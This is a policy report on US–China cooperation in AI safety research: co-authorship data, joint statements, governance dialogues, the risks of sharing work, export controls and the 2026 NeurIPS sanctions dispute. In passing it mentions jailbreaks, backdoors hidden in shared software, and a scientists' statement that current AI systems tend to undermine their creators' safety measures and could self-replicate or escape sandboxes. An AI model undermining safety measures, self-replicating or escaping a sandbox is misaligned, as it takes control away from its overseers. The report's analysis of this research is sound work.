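| Germany | 431 | 5.8% |
| United Kingdom | 412 | 6.1% |
| Canada | 248 | 10.1% |
| Australia | 198 | 12.6% |
| Singapore | at most 155 | at least 16% |

The thresholds would have been higher in earlier years, when every country published less. The US threshold is low enough that it should rarely matter in recent years.

There is more data on AI research as a whole than on AI safety. ETO's *Singapore's no exception*, which compares Pacific countries between 2016 and 2021, found that their joint AI research with China grew faster than their joint research with the United States, often by a wide margin. Only Singapore wrote more papers with China than with the United States in both 2016 and 2021. Australia and Japan worked more with the United States in 2016 but more with China by 2021. Taiwan and South Korea worked more with the United States in both years.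 British researchers also wrote slightly more AI papers with colleagues in China than with Americans in 2021, according to the 2023 AI Index.

These figures are not evidence about safety research. China's share of AI research as a whole is larger than its share of safety research, so Australian or British safety researchers may well still write more papers with Americans than with Chinese researchers. The United States also produces 1.7 times as much safety research as China in ETO's data, which gives other countries more potential American partners. No published count seems to show which partner is more common in safety research for any of these countries.

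### Papers on the most advanced models

People who argue for cooperation on AI safety often have the most capable models in mind, but research on these models is a small part of what ETO counts. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, collected a much narrower set of papers for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It gathered preprints and papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", and kept only research on large models or on AI models for science, accepting that this would exclude many safety papers on smaller models. It also excluded AI security topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Safety and security are harder to separate in Chinese, where one term, 人工智能安全, covers both.

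Concordia AI found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. That makes about 130 papers in all, and the latest rate is equivalent to about 180 a year. ETO's Chinese total for 2019–2024 averages about 1,100 a year and was well above that average by 2024, so Concordia AI counts at most a sixth as many papers a year. The share of joint papers could differ greatly between the two sets.

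The report's chapter on technical research sorts the papers by topic and research group but gives no figure for how many had co-authors in the United States or any other Western country, and nobody else seems to have published one. The chapter mentions a paper on the risks of AI agents in science by an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but it doesn't give the other authors' countries.

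Counting alone would not be enough to divide Concordia AI's papers into Chinese and joint ones, because Concordia AI and ETO define a Chinese paper differently. To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, who usually guided the work, and kept groups with at least one researcher in that position on three or more papers. This left 11 groups, including ByteDance's, which Concordia AI omitted from its map of Chinese safety groups because the researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States. If those researchers wrote a paper without outside co-authors and listed an American office, ETO would count it as American, with no Chinese author.

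Microsoft Research Asia presents the opposite problem. Concordia AI counts this Beijing laboratory as Chinese, while ETO lists Microsoft as an American organisation, with 326 safety articles. A paper by Microsoft researchers in Beijing and colleagues at Tsinghua University could therefore count as a US–China collaboration if it named only Microsoft and not the laboratory, even though all its authors worked in the same city.

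With about 130 papers, someone could settle these cases by hand, reading the affiliations on each paper and applying one rule throughout. This would measure the share of joint papers more reliably than its change over time. If a fifth of the papers were joint, there would be about 8 in the first seven months and 18 in the next six, so a few doubtful cases could change either share by several points. More recent papers would help. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a 2026 edition of the report and an interactive website on 14 July 2026.

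## Which kinds of safety work do the two sides write together?

American and Chinese scientists write three kinds of text about AI safety together: experimental papers, statements and research agendas signed by groups of scientists, and studies of AI governance. Experimental papers almost certainly make up most of the total. Joint safety papers probably number in the hundreds each year, while the signed statements and governance studies seem to number only a handful. Those statements and studies get most of the attention, though, and people who say the two countries still cooperate on AI safety tend to cite them.

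### Experiments

An experimental paper reports a test or a method. One might describe an adversarial attack (a small change to an input that causes a model to make a mistake) or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training). Another might propose a training method that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. A small team can often do this work on publicly available models, and it needs no agreement between governments.

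Such teams often grow out of personal ties. A Chinese student may earn a doctorate in the United States and return home to a university post, or spend a summer as an intern in an American company's lab, and keep writing with the same people. In the migration data described earlier, scientists who had moved between the two countries often kept writing with colleagues in the one they had left. Company labs also bring people together. The most prominent example in AI software, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning. This evidence is not specific to safety, but safety researchers probably meet in the same ways.

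How often Americans write with Chinese colleagues seems to depend on the topic. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, counts 389 papers with American authors, of which 29 had British co-authors, 17 Canadian, 14 German and 13 Chinese. China therefore ranks fourth, with about 3% of the American papers, though one more joint paper would put it level with Germany. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for AI safety as a whole, which include research on unwanted bias, China has been the top foreign partner of American researchers since 2017. If both sets of figures are right, Chinese co-authors must be more common in other areas of safety, such as robustness. The comparison is rough because the two sources collected their papers differently.

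Although China is a minor partner for the United States in bias research, the United States is by far China's largest, with 13 joint papers, followed by Britain (5), Hong Kong (3) and Italy (3).

Tests of whether advanced models have dangerous abilities are more sensitive, and two prominent collaborations on them stayed within one country or between allies, so neither would count as a US–China paper. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes a technical report in which researchers tested 18 leading models for warning signs in areas such as cyberattacks, biological risks, deception and self-replication. They followed a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory produced with Concordia AI itself, which is based in Beijing. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release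 in 2024.

### Statements and agendas

The best-known signed statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and Western countries. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five sessions.

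| Session | Date | What the participants called for or discussed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | October 2023 | coordinated global action on AI risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including self-replication |
| Venice | 2024 | research on how to verify claims about AI systems |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines, research on systems that are safe by design |
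| London | 2026 | joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The statements have become more urgent. Concordia AI notes that earlier ones mostly described the risks as future ones, while the Shanghai text says that some current systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. In London, the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. These documents report no experiments, and a database of scholarly articles may not include them.

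The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is closer to a paper. A committee of eight, including three professors at American universities and two at Tsinghua, drafted it and revised it over several rounds of comments from conference participants. Thirteen other contributors listed a Chinese institution, six of them Tsinghua, but the five writing coordinators came from MIT, the Montreal institute Mila and a Singapore government agency. It is hard to tell from a contributor list how much anyone wrote, but Chinese scientists seem to have done more to set the agenda than to write the text.

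The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 30 people wrote it, and the only one at an organisation based in China was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers. China also nominated a member of the expert panel, which gave only technical feedback. The United States is not on the report's list of nominating countries, although the list may be incomplete. If a database counted the writing team as authors, Ng's membership alone would make the report a joint US–China publication.

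Bengio, Russell and Zhang helped found IDAIS, sat on the Singapore drafting committee, and worked on the *International AI Safety Report* as chair or senior advisers. Because of this overlap, the three sets of documents are weaker evidence of broad cooperation than they would be if different people had produced each one.

The statements may still matter more than a typical paper, in ways that co-authorship figures do not measure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), concern about AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese researchers helped make safety a legitimate policy topic in China by taking part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signing an American non-profit's statement on extinction risk.

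### Governance research

Governance research deals with rules, institutions and terminology. The longest-running joint project is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which began in October 2019 and has had twelve rounds. Its main publication is a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI have also written together about AI safety as a global public good and about international scientific assessments of AI's risks.

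Much governance research on the two countries lists no Chinese institution among its authors' affiliations. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and corporate documents from both countries, about twice as many Chinese as American. They read the documents in the original languages, marked passages on particular risks, and judged how far the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users more about AI systems. All the authors listed American or British institutions, or none, so the study counts as US–UK work.

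Some of those findings may be out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American sources was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Other joint work has no author list, so a count of papers would miss it. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

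### Did research cooperation grow while official talks stalled?

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay for the UC San Diego blog China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation intensified while policy cooperation broke down. Li's examples of the breakdown include the American refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and a White House official's rejection of "global governance" of AI at the United Nations that September.

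Li gives three reasons why research cooperation survived. Both countries face the same technical risks, so each can use what the other learns. AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so researchers fill that role. Many of the people involved also know each other from places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, whose former staff and affiliates now work at Google DeepMind, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI.

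Li's essay cites meetings, signed documents and the glossary, but does not count papers. The meetings show persistence more clearly than growth, since IDAIS met once in 2023, twice in 2024, and once each in 2025 and 2026. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue better supports the claim that these ties can survive political trouble, because it continued through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of American administration. Li attributes this to private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and contrasts it with climate cooperation, which depended on support from national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

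Evidence from papers points the other way, at least for AI research in general. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* finds that the internationally co-authored share of machine learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and attributes this partly to reduced collaboration between China and the United States. It also treats slow growth in joint AI papers in 2021 as a sign of contraction, which overstates the case. The study does not separate safety research from other AI research, and Li writes mainly about governance, so machine learning researchers could be writing a smaller share of their papers together while a few dozen governance experts meet as often as before.

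Official contact has also resumed since Li wrote that no bilateral framework for AI cooperation had followed the leaders' October 2025 meeting. In July 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) still described a growing split. By September, the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

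Li's second reason is also weaker than it was. The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in time for a meeting of member states in Geneva in summer 2026. The AI panel is too new to compare with the climate panel, but researchers now have an official counterpart.

### Four risks of joint safety work

Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of safety research rivals could share at acceptable risk. They name four dangers:

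- Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It may help a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It may expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks.
- It may give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess how these dangers apply to four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluation covers methods for testing what a system can do and how safe it is.

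| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | unlikely, though some methods reveal new properties of a system | avoidable if partners check only facts that all of them know | possible, through chip designs or visits to data centres | possible, through backdoors in the checking tools |
| Protocols | very unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | minimal where knowledge is shared | avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | no direct route, but states can steer standards |
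| Infrastructure | possible, since general tools have many uses | possible, but partners would notice more easily | possible where it builds on national systems | particularly exposed to misuse and tampering |
| Evaluation | little direct effect | possible, through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | depends on the subject tested | small for shared benchmarks, larger for joint tests |

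Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation. They add that governments should not avoid the harder areas altogether. Some work in these areas looks fairly safe. Partners can test whether a model gives biased answers without sharing secrets, and rivals could work together on high-level testing software like *Inspect*, which the British safety institute developed. Joint tests of a model's hacking ability are much riskier, because partners may have to share details of the defences the model would attack.

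Verification could also expose sensitive information, since an inspector counting the chips in a data centre may learn how its security works. The proposed remedy is to limit what each partner can see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. They also suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, to guard against backdoors.

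Their four areas fit some kinds of joint work better than others. They place international reviews of the evidence, such as the interim report of May 2024 that preceded the *International AI Safety Report*, under protocols. These reviews are the most visible texts that scientists from both countries produce together, and they may exist partly because protocols are one of the easier areas. Jailbreak papers belong partly under evaluation, which includes attempts to make a model misbehave. Alignment training, the subject of many experimental papers, does not fit neatly into any of the four areas. The ranking therefore gives little guidance on a large part of what American and Chinese researchers write together.

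Bucknall and colleagues also base their judgements mostly on reasoning and historical comparison. Their closest thing to a recorded abuse involves technical standards. Trade rules require countries to use international standards, and Chinese actors have largely pushed through some of these standards themselves, then imposed them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse the exception.

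### Is joint safety work safe to do?

One objection to joint safety work is that safety research often makes AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This can make a chatbot both less likely to give harmful answers and more useful. Testing can have the same effect. Researchers have asked models to "think step by step" to find the upper limit of their abilities, and the built-in instructions of some reasoning models now include this technique. A 2023 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Oliver Guest and colleagues raised the concern that rivals might hold back from joint safety work because it could make AI more capable.

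A broader objection is that any collaboration can pass on knowledge, whatever its subject. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that American ventures in China significantly helped the Chinese technology industry. Researchers who work together for a year learn methods and habits that never appear in the paper. This objection applies most to joint tests that give partners access to unreleased models or shared computers. It applies least to experiments on public models with published results, because outsiders can learn much of the same from the paper.

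Another concern is whether Chinese co-authors are independent of their government. Li notes that China's AI safety network includes two research institutes with direct government ties, so Western researchers may wonder whether a colleague's position is personal or official. In July 2025, a Chinese planning official confirmed that several institutions had set up the network with government support, according to Concordia AI. Independence matters more for statements and governance studies than for experiments, because other laboratories can often rerun an experiment to check it.

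American officials have made a more political case against cooperation. The Trump administration told agencies in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Even when preparing for talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

A common argument for cooperation is that rivals can share safety methods without sharing everything else. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. This was possible because both countries wanted to avoid accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the systems they protect, so the precedent supports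 cooperation on a few well-chosen topics better than cooperation in general.

Others emphasise the drawbacks of staying apart. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued in the newspaper China Daily that the two countries do not need shared laws to do joint research, report incidents or test models for dangerous flaws together. He may be too optimistic about testing, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas for cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. That is a good reason to have a hotline, but a weaker reason for researchers to write papers together.

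Another article from Xiao's institute, Tsinghua CISS, argues that the remaining obstacles are more political than technical, because experts have already discussed many of the technical questions at IDAIS and similar meetings. It recommends starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before official talks. An American sceptic could see this request as an attempt to trade safety cooperation for relief from export controls.

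According to Mint, Bessent said that the official dialogue's aims included a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, a kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. He also wanted the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models. The risk of doing so depends heavily on whether they compare general methods or the specific techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

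## Do entity listings and export controls stop joint papers?

American export controls do not forbid joint papers. An Entity List entry restricts the goods, software and technology that people may send to a listed organisation, and the regulations exempt research that its authors intend to publish. A joint project can still break the rules if the partners exchange things like chips, private code or an unreleased model. Listings may also discourage collaboration that the law allows. Joint work with a group of listed universities fell after 2019, but no study has shown how much of the fall the listings caused.

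### What an entry forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List under the Export Administration Regulations. For many entries, the licence requirement covers everything under the regulations, including ordinary office computers, while for others it covers only more sensitive items. It also binds people outside the United States who pass on American items. For many entries, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. The regulations define "technology" as the information needed to develop, make or use a product.

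In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) counted 3 Chinese firms on the Entity List in 1997 and 345 in 2022. They use Huawei as their example of what a listing does. After BIS listed the company in 2019, Google could no longer provide it with services, and Huawei developed its own phone operating system.

The regulations do not cover published information, or software and technology that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. They define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption applies whoever the partner is, including a listed university. Sending a draft manuscript to a foreign co-author, a reviewer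 or a conference organiser also counts as publishing it if the authors intend to make it public once it is accepted.

Suppose a laboratory at Berkeley and one at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the list, study jailbreaks together.

| What the Berkeley laboratory does | Licence needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discusses published methods | no | the information is already public |
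| Sends a draft of the joint paper | no | the authors intend to publish it |
| Posts its code online for anyone to use | no | the code is public |
| Ships an American-made server to Harbin | yes | the exemption covers information, not equipment |
| Passes on a company's private code or unreleased model | probably | the company does not intend to publish it |
| Lets a sponsor keep some results secret, then shares them | probably | the secret results no longer count as fundamental research |

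The exemption covers the results of the research, but controlled technology released to a partner for the research still needs a licence. Advanced AI chips need one for any recipient in China, whether or not it is on the list.

Much joint safety work probably doesn't require an export licence, because it uses public models and its results are published. Tests of unreleased models are more likely to require one. For example, an American company would probably need a licence to let a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List test a private model by giving it a copy.

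### Listed institutions that publish AI research

Several universities and companies on the Entity List publish research on AI, and some of it concerns safety.

| Institution | Year of listing | Relevant work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beihang University, Beijing | 2001 | robustness to adversarial attacks |
| Huawei | 2019 | language models and AI chips |
| SenseTime | 2019 | computer vision and large models |
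| Megvii | 2019 | face recognition |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 2020 | language processing, including a well-known survey, written with Huawei researchers, of false statements by language models |
| CloudWalk | 2020 | face recognition |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 2025 | large open models |

The Commerce Department listed SenseTime and Megvii for their alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, and the Harbin Institute of Technology for supporting the Chinese military. The March 2025 listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, is probably the most important for safety research, because Chinese and Western AI researchers have met at its annual conference. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke by video at the conference's session on safety and alignment.

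A listing can also have consequences outside export law, because other agencies use the list. The National Science Foundation plans to bar listed organisations from projects it funds, starting in fiscal year 2027, according to Tang's *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (2026).

The 2025 rule that would extend the restrictions to subsidiaries is still on hold. On 9 November 2026, as the first suspension ran out, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as part of the US–China trade truce, under which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports.

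The rule would cover any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. Stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another would be covered. Control without ownership would not be enough, and the rule excludes American companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Until the suspension ends, a parent's restrictions do not apply to a separate subsidiary that BIS has not listed by name. In research, the change would mostly affect company laboratories. An American university sending equipment to an unlisted subsidiary of SenseTime would then need a licence, but the two could still write papers together on published methods.

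### How the SDN list differs

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the SDN list, which is much stricter than the Entity List. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the SDN list and may not provide them with services. An Entity List entry restricts exports but allows most other dealings, including payments, conversations and the publication of papers.

The Treasury also keeps a list of non-SDN companies that it links to China's military industry, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary for people who work in AI, that list only stops Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities and does not affect academic work.

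It is less clear whether reviewing or publishing an SDN's paper is a forbidden service, and according to the commentary, no court has ruled on it. American sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, but the exemption covers finished works more clearly than help in producing them. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a forbidden service under certain conditions, such as no payment and no technical assistance. Peer review involves more than that, since editors assign reviewers and authors revise in response to comments.

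An older decision points towards allowing collaboration. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. Journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could therefore go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) recounts. OFAC's position at the time left substantial rewriting and co-authorship in more doubt than ordinary editing. The decision concerned embargoed countries, so it does not settle what an American may do with a person or institution on the SDN list.

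### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published that year's author handbook, which included a clause on sanctions. The foundation claimed that American law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so it would not accept or publish papers from those institutions. The clause linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the SDN list and several lists with milder restrictions.

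Taken literally, the clause would have excluded Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. It could also have stopped joint papers, since a paper by an American and a Huawei researcher would have been rejected. The Wire China understood the ban to cover the collaborators of listed organisations too. But the clause had little to do with the Entity List, which is run by the Commerce Department and is not included in the Treasury's search tool. Being on the Entity List would not by itself have made the Harbin Institute of Technology appear in a search.

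American law did not require such a broad ban. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the United States limits business with the organisations in the database but has no rules about publishing their research or letting them attend conferences. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously excluded only organisations on the SDN list.

Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS did not correct the mistake, according to the text in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). The next day the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott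 and said it planned to drop NeurIPS from its own list, as Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national umbrella body for scientific societies, condemned the policy on 26 March. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes it as saying that NeurIPS had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". On 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for travel funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also announced that researchers applying for CAST projects could no longer cite papers from that year's conference as representative achievements.

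That penalty is narrower than some accounts suggest. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST)'s *Statement* (2026) applies it only to CAST's own projects, and CAST would still recognise the academic influence of a paper that a Chinese scientific society had evaluated. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that CAST's decisions influence tenure and grants much more widely. Either way, a young researcher could reasonably worry about the penalty when choosing where to send a paper.

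Some people outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although neither her institution nor her nationality put her on any list. An AI-generated summary of Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers who turned down senior roles. The summary also wrongly puts Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the SDN list.

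On 27 March, soon after CAST's statement, NeurIPS apologised and withdrew the broad ban. The organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, an explanation that was still on the conference's front page in the autumn (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only SDNs and people or institutions that the foundation "reasonably believes" represent or are affiliated with them. The corrected page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

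*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes NeurIPS's quick reversal of the ban largely to Chinese influence in the field. It estimates that mainland institutions produce about 12% to 15% of the conference's accepted papers. They also supply many of its reviewers, whom NeurIPS needs more than ever. The Wire China cites a higher estimate, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025. This pressure probably hurried the reversal, but the foundation also had a good reason to drop the ban, which was much broader than the law required.

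The correction may not have satisfied Chinese institutions. Yicai and Global Times reported that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list, so a rule limited to that list would still cover many of them. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its position. One researcher at a Chinese university was unsure whether to submit, and a former area chair (a senior organiser of reviews) knew many colleagues who had decided not to because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Chinese scientific bodies, including CAST, had also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

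It is unknown how many Chinese researchers stayed away, as NeurIPS seems to have published no 2026 figures by country. The conference kept some Chinese ties, since its organising committee still included chairs from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. NeurIPS (2026) also reported receiving 477 workshop proposals, a significant increase on the year before, but did not break them down by country.

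The China Computer Federation may not have carried out its threat either. An undated Shanghai Jiao Tong University page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, lists NeurIPS 2026 in the federation's top rank, but the page may be out of date. Even a lower rank might have little effect. After the federation downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to IJCAI's 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

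### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

IEEE went further than the rules required, as NeurIPS later did. In May 2019, soon after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers or handling them as editors. IEEE was concerned that reviewers see technical information before it is public. Huawei employees could still submit papers, publish them and attend conferences.

IEEE's restriction therefore would not have stopped a joint paper by Huawei and an American university, but the first version of the NeurIPS policy would have. The China Computer Federation responded to each by urging its members to stop cooperating with the organisation responsible.

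IEEE lifted its restriction in early June 2019, after the Commerce Department clarified that the export rules allowed Huawei employees to take part in peer review. In 2026, NeurIPS changed its own interpretation of the rules without a comparable clarification from OFAC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers this solution more fragile, because the foundation could change its mind if OFAC became stricter. That worry is reasonable for SDNs, but a return to the broader ban seems unlikely, since the foundation has publicly acknowledged that the law does not require it.

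### China's export controls on AI

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to its catalogue of controlled technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 would require a licence. The public could comment until 15 November, and as of 20 November the government had not settled the final scope.

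The restricted technologies include the weights, source code and designs of the most advanced models. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, gives three criteria, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 2 trillion parameters
- at least 10^26 operations of computing power in training
- a place in the top ten of a domestic or international ranking

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which a model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. This matters to researchers because many models could meet one of Colville's criteria but not both of the newspaper's conditions.

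Some of the listed technologies are safety tools. Highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated content would need a licence, and so would AI that finds security flaws in software. The government would ban the export of some systems for checking the authenticity of content in China's cross-border data, and of AI that generates malicious code above certain thresholds. Colville includes escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and self-replication among the capabilities covered. Safety researchers test models for these capabilities. A joint project that built a highly capable attacking agent in Beijing to test defences could fall under the ban if the Chinese partner sent the agent abroad.

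China's proposed export controls would mostly not cover published research. In etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Exports for joint research that uses resources outside China would qualify for automatic licences, as would open-source releases. Foreign users could keep using restricted Chinese models through an app or online interface without an export licence.

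The Chinese exemption seems narrower than the American one in one respect. The American regulations treat a draft that authors send to a co-author for publication as already published. The spokesperson's wording covers technology that is already public, which may not include a Chinese researcher's unpublished code or results. The final rules may settle this.

Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of any of the 40 technologies before making them. The requirement also covers transfers already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it abroad, put it under foreign ownership or control, or do anything else the ministry later specifies.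 Writing a paper with an American is not on that list, but a joint project could require registration if the Chinese partner licensed its deepfake detector to an American university.

The effect on joint safety papers is likely to be small as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their models openly. American researchers already use Alibaba's Qwen models in their papers, and they would have fewer Chinese models to study if the automatic licences turned out to be slow or hard to get.

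### Co-authorship before and after a listing

No published study seems to have measured how a listing changes joint work on AI safety. The closest evidence on papers is Lu and Xiao's *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (2025), which covers 361,573 journal publications by seven Chinese universities with links to the defence industry, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology. These universities' papers with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, whether the Chinese or the American side led the work. Their papers with other countries kept growing until 2023, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

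Something other than the new listings probably started the decline. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University had been on the list since 2001, and the group's joint papers grew for more than a decade while they were on it. The Commerce Department announced the listing of the two Harbin universities in May 2020, not May 2019 as Lu and Xiao state, and the remaining three joined in December 2020. Joint papers began to fall before or around the time these five were listed, and a paper can take a year or more to write and publish. The new listings may have deepened the decline.

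Lu and Xiao acknowledge that they have not measured a causal effect. They compare 4,407 collaborations led by American institutions with 203,112 led by the seven universities, but the larger figure looks wrong. It is more than half of everything the universities published and probably includes many papers with no American author. Their data cover journals in all fields, so they provide little evidence about AI.

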